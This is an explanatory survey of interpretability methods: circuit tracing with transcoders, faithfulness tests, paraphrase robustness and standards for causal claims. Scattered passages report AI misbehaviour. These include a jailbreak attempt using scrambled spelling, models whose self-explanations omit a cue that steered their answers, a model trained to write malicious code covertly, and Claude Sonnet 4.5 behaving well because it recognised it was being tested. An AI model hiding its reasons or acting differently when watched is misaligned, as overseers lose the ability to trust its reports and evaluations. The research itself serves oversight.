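A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at one layer, but not how the model computes them. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for describing the computation as well. They train a more readable network to imitate parts of a model, put it in place of those parts, and trace how the resulting substitute model reaches an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The findings directly describe the substitute, and they hold for Haiku only if the two compute in the same way.

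### Imitating the MLP blocks

The substitute, or replacement model, consists of transcoders. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. It has far more units than the block, but only a few fire at a time. Ameisen and colleagues call these units features. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

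a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists how strongly that layer's features fire, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP block. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the prediction error at all layers and penalises feature activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which fired per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

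When transcoders replace every MLP block at once, errors at one layer feed into the next. Ameisen and colleagues measured the effect on a small 18-layer research model, not on Haiku. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. The test was hard because it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded obvious next words.

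### From the substitute to a graph

Because the substitute model is wrong half the time, it cannot reliably explain any particular answer. The researchers therefore correct it for each prompt before drawing an attribution graph.

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each word.
2. Run the substitute with these patterns held fixed. Wherever a transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, add the difference back as an error term.
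3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the answer.
4. Prune the graph by removing features and connections with little influence on the answer.
5. Group features with similar roles by hand and give each group a label.

In step 3, a contribution is the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose feature A has a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to feature C, feature B has a strength of 1 and a weight of −0.5 to C, and an error term adds 0.5. The input to C is then 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. The contributions add up exactly only because the researchers have fixed the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream.

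The error terms make the repaired substitute agree with the original on this prompt by construction, so the agreement isn't evidence that the two share a mechanism. Error terms also have no inputs in the graph, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one example, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

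Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It omits how an induction head finds the right place, which is something older methods could explain. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945 but didn't show how Haiku had picked out the correct year.

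Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. By default, a graph also shows only active features, although inactive ones can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are normally on but are suppressed by a familiar name. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers need to know what switched those features off, but the graph omits them because they are inactive.

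Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand because single features can be too specific. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that fired on all twelve. They admit that the grouping is subjective and probably loses information. They did not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams deliberately omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about maths.

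The cross-layer design also shortens paths. When the research model had to match Copenhagen with its country, single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph merged the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model contains the longer chain, the graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

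### Two questions about 36 + 59

Addition suits the method because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature fires. The graph for "36 + 59 =" has two main paths.

One path estimates the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers that end in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for a sum that ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together identify the answer. The individual steps resemble the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models, but the graph also shows how they connect.

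Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs a feature for the pair 6 and 9 before it can have one for the sum. A feature adds up its inputs, so if each input depends on only one of the two numbers, a and b, the total is f(a) + g(b) plus a constant. Suppose such a feature detected a sum of 5 by firing on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, meaning that both totals were positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same amount, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the feature would fire on a sum of 4 or 6 as well. The same limit applies to the model's neurons, so the model must also have an intermediate step, though not necessarily the one in the graph.

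When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for the original answer in this conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of a carried digit. "How does it add?" is therefore at least two questions: which computation produces 95, and what Haiku writes when asked for an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the answers differ because Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while training directly shaped its method of adding.

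The best evidence for parallel paths comes from interventions. Suppressing the features for a last digit weakened the rest of the last-digit path but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. In the schoolbook method, by contrast, a change in the last digits could affect the tens through the carry.

The changes in the final answer are harder to interpret. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But the schoolbook method would also give 98 for 39 + 59, so this result doesn't distinguish the two methods. Suppressing the feature for the final 9 produced 91, although adding 6 to 6 should give a number that ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such numbers.

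The feature for 6 and 9 also fires outside explicit sums. The correct year for a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* is 1995, which Haiku seems to find by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. The feature is therefore more general than the first example suggested. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition.

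The researchers mislabelled some features even with every sum available. Judging from ordinary text, they had thought one feature detected sums that end in 5, when it actually detected the pair 6 and 9. They expect labels for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal, to be much less accurate.

### Testing graphs on the original model

Researchers test a graph by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

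Some results of such a test are nearly guaranteed. If the graph has A feeding B and B feeding C, the researchers' way of suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because the direct connection comes from the model's fixed weights. Only the effects on C and on the answer provide new information. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph includes an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

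The researchers labelled and grouped the features before they ran these interventions, which guards against choosing labels to fit the results. However, they often had to push features well below zero to change an answer, and Ameisen and colleagues typically reported the range of layers with the largest effect. The tests are better evidence for the broad order of steps than for the strength of any connection.

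A stricter test is to make the same change in the original model and the repaired substitute, then compare everything that happens afterwards. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the response. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so a substitute can match the model's activations more closely without matching its mechanism more closely.

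Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and they believe even these cases cover only a small part of what the model does on those prompts. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist. They would treat a failure to find dangerous reasoning with this method as only slight evidence that a model was safe.

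### When a substitute memorises its data

Chris Olah, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, later showed in a small example how a transcoder can give the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, began with a network that receives a list of numbers, most of them zero, and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number:

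|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. A transcoder trained on varied lists learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over in the transcoder's training data. The original network treats p like any other list, but the transcoder developed a feature that recognised p as a whole and output it in one step:

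p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature behaves as follows on the first three numbers.

| Input | Output of the original network | Output of the memorised feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.8, 1, 1) | (0.8, 1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The faithful solution needs three features for the input p, while memorising p takes only one, so the sparsity penalty favours memorising. The transcoder keeps features for the three separate numbers to handle inputs such as (1, 0, 0), but changes them so they don't activate on p. Olah found that memorisation depended on how often p appeared multiplied by how strongly training rewarded sparsity. In one experiment, the transcoder memorised p when it made up just 5 percent of the data.

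The second row of the table suggests a way to catch the problem. When the first input falls from 1 to 0.8, only the first output of the original network changes, but all three outputs of the memorised feature do. A layer's Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities, one for each pair of input and output. Olah proposed adding a penalty to training for any difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

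Calculating every sensitivity would be very slow in a large model, so Olah compared how the two layers respond to small changes in random directions. The penalty removed the memorised feature from the example, but the features for the three separate numbers remained slightly distorted.

Olah describes the results as preliminary and points out two difficulties. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but barely fire. And if a real model spreads each property over many neurons, some of its sensitivities are side effects of the overlap, so a good transcoder shouldn't reproduce them all. A transcoder also has to match the model after every layer, which limits how far it can diverge, just as two sorting programs that had to have the same contents in memory after each step would probably be the same program.

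### How much of a real transcoder follows the model

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared Jacobians in real models. They studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features nearly copied single neurons, with cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 in both their read and write directions. These "neuron features" were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers.

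In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian agreed with the MLP's mainly because of the neuron features. Most of these features also recurred in a second run trained from a different seed. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features had a close match, compared with about 2,200 of the other 24,000.

We would expect this if many of the remaining features were artifacts of the transcoder, but it doesn't prove that they are. As the previous section showed, a group of features can describe the same region of activation space with different directions in each run. Some disagreement between Jacobians may also be harmless, given Olah's point about overlap.

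The results also weaken the case for replacing neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that a substitute built from a model's most active neurons did worse than transcoders, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same at first. But when they trained a single linear correction for the neurons' combined output, the substitute's predictions were closer to the original model's than a transcoder's were. Its reconstruction error was still much higher, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

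Transcoder features detect specific phrases better than single neurons do. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, judging by the text that activated it most, while single neurons almost never did. Neurons also had clear meanings mainly when they fired strongly, and were harder to interpret at ordinary activation levels.

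### Paraphrases and certified bounds

A feature that represents part of a sentence's meaning should usually stay active when the sentence is reworded. Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, using autoencoders and transcoders for five model families. They replaced one or more words with synonyms, or had a language model rephrase the sentence, and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap across layers.

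| Model | Autoencoder, one word changed | Autoencoder, sentence rephrased | Transcoder, one word changed | Transcoder, sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | Not tested | Not tested |

An overlap of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.13 means that about five did. Other paraphrases could lower the overlap further, so these figures are upper bounds on the worst-case overlap. An auditor who judges a request by a model's top features could therefore reach a different verdict if someone reworded the request.

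But a change in features is a fault in the substitute only if the model's own computation stayed the same. Ladner and Althoff report that the underlying model's next-word prediction changed for 21 percent of the mildest paraphrases. In those cases, a faithful substitute should have changed too. A dictionary synonym may also not fit the sentence, in which case a different response from the model would be reasonable.

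They therefore measured faithfulness separately. For each layer, they took the activations produced by the paraphrases and drew a region around them. They then looked for the smallest δ such that

‖MLP(h) − transcoder(h)‖ ≤ δ for every activation h in the region

where the bars stand for the largest difference in any single number. For an autoencoder, the comparison is with the activation it is supposed to rebuild. A search for bad cases gives a lower limit on δ, and a program that reasons about the whole region at once proves an upper limit. If the search finds a difference of 0.6 and the program proves that none exceeds 1, the worst case lies somewhere between.

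In GPT-2, the proven limit for the autoencoder at layer 1 was below 1, but paraphrasing changed the model's residual stream by similar amounts. Both limits rose in later layers, so the growing gap is not just a weakness of the proof. The gap was generally larger for transcoders than for autoencoders. Ladner and Althoff think the later layers may be too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

They then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 with a loss that penalised the largest possible error over a region instead of at single points. This lowered the proven limit by about 90 percent and reduced the average number of active features to 13.9. Yet only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mostly to GPT-2's sensitivity to wording, since the retrained autoencoder follows the model much more closely.

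The guarantees cover one layer at a time because current programs can't track a region through a whole language model without the limits becoming too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff leave cross-layer transcoders, the kind used for Haiku, to future work.

### Successors to attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers soon began to explain the attention patterns that the original method had held fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains these patterns by the features that interact to produce them and adds this information to the graphs. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have also replicated and extended the original method, as they report on Neuronpedia.

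Later work has applied the method to other kinds of model and introduced new tests. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks of an image generator with transcoders and added no error terms. The resulting images kept the originals' composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changes a single fact inside a language model with an established editing method and compares the attribution graphs from before and after. Because the researchers know which fact they changed, they can independently check where the graphs locate it. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph by hand.

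In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues use a method that needs no substitute network. They calculate how a small change in the residual stream at a given layer would affect the model's present and later outputs, and average this over 1,000 prompts. This gives each word in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, and suggest that the model uses it as a shared workspace for reasoning.

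The researchers tested this abstraction in several ways. In swapping experiments, they exchanged the strengths of two words' directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. A different output word alone would be weak evidence, because the directions are defined by their effect on words. The evidence is stronger if the model also uses the new concept in its reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but had trouble with complex reasoning.

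Gurnee and colleagues also studied models whose training had given them known faults. In a model disposed to write malicious code, the active words included "secretly" and "trick". In another test, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations without an interruption, and removing the implanted representations largely reversed the improvement. This result is stronger evidence than a plausible list of words, because the workspace account had predicted it.

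The directions come from averages, not from training a map to fit a hypothesis, so they avoid the problem with flexible alignment maps. But an average over many prompts can miss what a direction does in a particular context. The method also covers mainly concepts that a single token can express, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues consider the result an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace, which is only a small part of what the model computes.

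## Standards of proof for interpretability claims

Researchers found many of the problems in earlier sections only by testing assumptions that the original researchers had not stated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked how often papers state such assumptions. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a result to support one causal claim over its rivals. For example, if a researcher patches a head and the answer changes, she can conclude that the head normally helps produce the answer only if the patch didn't activate some other pathway.

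### An audit of published papers

Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One person coded each paper on four questions.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 implicitly |
| Does the main text state the assumptions behind it? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
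| Do the researchers try to prove an assumption wrong? | 0 fully, 3 in part, 7 not at all |
| Do they offer a score, such as faithfulness, in place of the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart both set out to criticise existing methods.

Two other people then coded 30 papers from their abstracts and publication details. Neither found a dedicated section on assumptions, but abstracts wouldn't be expected to contain one, so this adds little to the first result. Under a strict rule, 19 papers used scores in place of assumptions, and 26 did under a looser one. The two coders agreed on whether an abstract disclosed its assumptions only 57 percent of the time.

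Lin and Liu did not choose the ten papers at random, and they say that the results can't show how common the problem is. Some of their codings are also debatable. For example, they record no attempt by Wang and colleagues to prove an assumption wrong, but that team searched for gaps in its own indirect object circuit and reported the ones it found. The audit is fairly good evidence that papers seldom list their assumptions, but weaker evidence that researchers ignore them.

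The proposed remedy comes from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect say early what the claim depends on. Authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and on what basis, and number their assumptions in the main text. They would test each assumption, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.

### What activation patching takes for granted

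Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching.

- **The circuit is complete.** The chosen parts have to account for every route to the behaviour. Suppose someone finds that three name mover heads write most of the answer and claims that GPT-2 small can't do the task without them. The claim fails because backup heads take over when the three are gone.
- **Patching wakes no dormant path.** Suppose swapping a direction always changes the output as predicted, and a researcher claims that the network normally carries its input along that direction. In the small network described earlier, this is false, because the swap activates a number that is otherwise always zero.
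- **The metric captures the behaviour.** Suppose a circuit gives "Mary" a logit of 5, "John" 2 and "them" 7. The logit difference between the names is a healthy 3, so a researcher might claim that the circuit completes the sentence correctly. In fact it would write "them".

Other methods have their own assumptions. Someone who explains a behaviour with autoencoder features assumes that the dictionary recovers the model's own units, which Leask and colleagues showed is not a safe assumption. Someone who reports a high IIA assumes that training the alignment map found a real match, and Sutter and colleagues showed that this is not safe either.

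### Matching a claim to its rung

Researchers also need to know what kind of evidence a claim requires. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions in three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. A shop might notice that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which is an association. Whether a discount on toothpaste would sell more floss is a question about an intervention. Whether a particular customer would have bought floss if the toothpaste had sold out is a counterfactual question. Evidence from one level can't settle a question at a higher level.

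Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Can a probe predict refusal from a layer's activations? | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of attack |
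| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse? | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the methods supported. They assigned each claim to a rung by its verb, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so the figure depends on how literally people read these words. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

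When patching a set of parts changes the output, the experiment shows that changing those parts is enough to shift the behaviour on average. It does not show that the parts are necessary for the behaviour, or that no other set would have the same effect. Researchers often call such a set "the mechanism", which claims more than the experiment supports. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the top rung because it concerns what would have happened on a given prompt without those parts.

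Counterfactual claims are easier to test in a network than in medicine, where nobody can see how a treated patient would have fared untreated. A researcher can run a prompt twice and change one activation the second time. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. If she asks what the model would have done had it not recognised a request as harmful, she doesn't know which change to the activations would correspond to that. She also has to decide what to hold fixed. With the name mover heads, for instance, the answer depends on whether the backup heads are free to respond. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching gives a true counterfactual answer.

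### Controls for each variable

An intervention can also change the output for a reason unrelated to the claim. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a separate control for each variable and tests the idea on models that explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why, three of the four models mentioned the cue as a reason in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth in 6.4 percent.

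When writing an explanation that doesn't mention the cue, a model may still use its internal record of the cue, or it may construct a reason from the answer alone. Three kinds of evidence could seem to favour the first possibility, and each needs its own control.

| Evidence | Another way to get it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for any text | Equally important components of the same kind and layer |
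| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activation would | Activations from a run with a different cue |
| A direction predicts the cue, and changing it affects the explanation | Other directions at the same site would have a similar effect | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels |

The researcher subtracts the control's effect from the original effect and bases the claim only on the remainder. In one case, a direction tracked the cue almost perfectly and changed the explanation more than a random direction with matching geometry did. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about which cue the model had seen, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Most researchers would probably have stopped after the random-direction control.

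No evidence from the three main models passed its control. A fourth model passed one test, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed control as "not established" rather than as evidence that the model does not use the cue, since the model might use it through a route that nobody tested.

### The margin of error on a sample

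Even a well-controlled score can be wrong by chance. The IIA of 0.92 in the first section's example came from only 50 pairs of inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats such a score as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. If a researcher runs n random tests, each scored from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sample average differs from the true average by no more than

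√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With 50 pairs, the margin is √(3.69/100), or 0.19, so the true IIA could be as low as 0.73. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is 0.043. A margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400 pairs.

The formula is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. If she checks the score as she goes and stops when it looks good, the score may be high only by chance. Asiaee therefore divides the 5 percent risk of error among all the points at which she could stop, which widens the margin at 1,000 tests from 0.043 to 0.095. A second method, which gives narrower margins when the scores vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments. Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided they reweight the results to match the original population.

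Asiaee applied the method to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Restoring the normal activations of 13 heads on corrupted prompts recovered 97 percent of the normal logit difference, and 357 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 95 percent. Restoring only three name mover heads recovered 96 percent. But backup heads can perform the same function, so a certified recovery score can be accurate without showing that the restored heads are necessary.

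The certificate also applies only to the chosen interventions. In one experiment, Asiaee halved a layer in a network that classifies handwritten digits and compared the result with the original while swapping activations between inputs. The two networks agreed 99 percent of the time when each value had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but only 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Because the certificate covers an average, it can also miss rare failures that a compact proof would have to allow for.

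### A common benchmark

Researchers often choose their own tasks and scores when testing a new method, which makes it hard to tell whether the method is an improvement. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to standardise the comparison. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The five models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 small, and one trained to contain a known circuit. Everyone uses the same prompt pairs for patching, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

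One track compares methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. One score is higher for circuits that perform better, and the other measures how far their performance is above or below the full model's. A version of EAP-IG, the method Rai and colleagues used, did best overall. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, its circuits' distance from the full model was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

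The ranking is different on the model with a known circuit, where Mueller and colleagues could check how well each method separated the true connections from the rest. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overall winner scored 0.71, and another version of EAP-IG scored 0.81. Patching every connection individually, which had the best distance score on GPT-2 small, scored 0.28. They ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may partly explain its low score. One artificial circuit can't settle whether the method with the most faithful circuits also finds the right connections, but this result is a reason not to assume that it does.

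The other track compares methods for locating a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list of options. DAS, which trains a rotation to find the variable, did best, while autoencoder features were no better than single neurons. When Gemma answered multiple-choice questions, the IIA for the answer's position averaged 79 percent for DAS, 56 percent for neurons and 48 percent for autoencoder features. All the methods did poorly at finding the carried digit in addition. Either the methods missed it, or the models don't carry digits, which would fit the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found.

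Even when one method beats another on a benchmark, the benchmark's rules may reward the wrong thing. For instance, Mueller and colleagues allow non-linear alignment maps, which can fit almost any algorithm if they are flexible enough. The private test for the indirect object task uses new names and objects, which should reveal maps that only memorise.

### Useful results or full understanding

Researchers also disagree about what this testing is for. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen because success on them would suggest progress towards making advanced AI safe. The team also advises researchers to try simple methods such as prompting and steering before designing new ones.

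The team came to this view through its work with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, but found it unclear what a lower error meant. It learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, the researchers expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

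Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants to find circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and compares understanding a mechanism to using a debugger instead of adding print statements to a program. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, which matters because future systems may differ greatly from current ones.

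Gao cites the smaller size of recent circuits as evidence of progress. The indirect object circuit has more than two dozen heads of 64 channels each, while recent circuits for behaviours of similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. The recent circuits also pass a somewhat stricter ablation test, which uses averages over all the training text rather than over prompts for the task. However, Gao's team found them in models it had trained to be sparse, and it is not yet known whether the approach extends to ordinary models.

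The two sides would treat a leaky but useful abstraction differently. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Subtracting the direction removed only part of the problem, so the direction is a leaky description of how the model recognises tests. Nanda's team still counts the work as a success because it made a broken evaluation informative again. The team does not require a complete account, and Méloux and colleagues similarly allow that prediction and control may not need a unique explanation.

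Gao would presumably accept the result but treat the leak as unfinished work. The next model might recognise tests in another way, and nobody would know when the direction had stopped working. Joshi and colleagues make the related objection that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In this case, steering might increase bad behaviour simply by disrupting the model. A researcher could check this by pushing the activations equally far in unrelated directions. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports Nanda's approach, adds that a proxy task tends to diverge from the real goal as people optimise for it.

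One commenter on Gao's post objected to the ambitious view, arguing that no human can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that a perfect answer to even one question requires proof that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. Self-repair also makes weaker arguments unreliable. The commenter saw little difference between pragmatists and ambitious researchers who settle for good approximations. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. Nanda's team doesn't want ambitious work to stop.

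### Whether strict standards would stall exploration

Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. If journals required circuits to pass these tests, they could not publish any. They would have rejected the indirect object circuit, although later researchers learned a great deal by testing it. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a similar worry about judging research by its expected impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful.

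This is a strong objection to requiring that every result pass the hardest test, but Lin and Liu ask only that researchers state their assumptions. They answer the charge that this is premature by noting that researchers already rely on these assumptions whenever they make a causal claim. Papers that make no such claim would be exempt. Lin and Liu accept that the statements could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to watch for it. Joshi and colleagues also grant that a method that merely works may be enough for exploration, though not for a system whose failure could do serious harm.

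Eftekharizadeh's procedure divides the questions into three parts, one for trying out methods freely, one for fixing the remaining choices, and one for a single final test. Researchers can explore as loosely as they like, because favourable results from the first two parts don't count as evidence for the final claim. Controls are then needed mainly for that claim. Someone who finds that patching a head changes how often a model refuses can publish that result straight away, as long as she doesn't call the head "the refusal mechanism".
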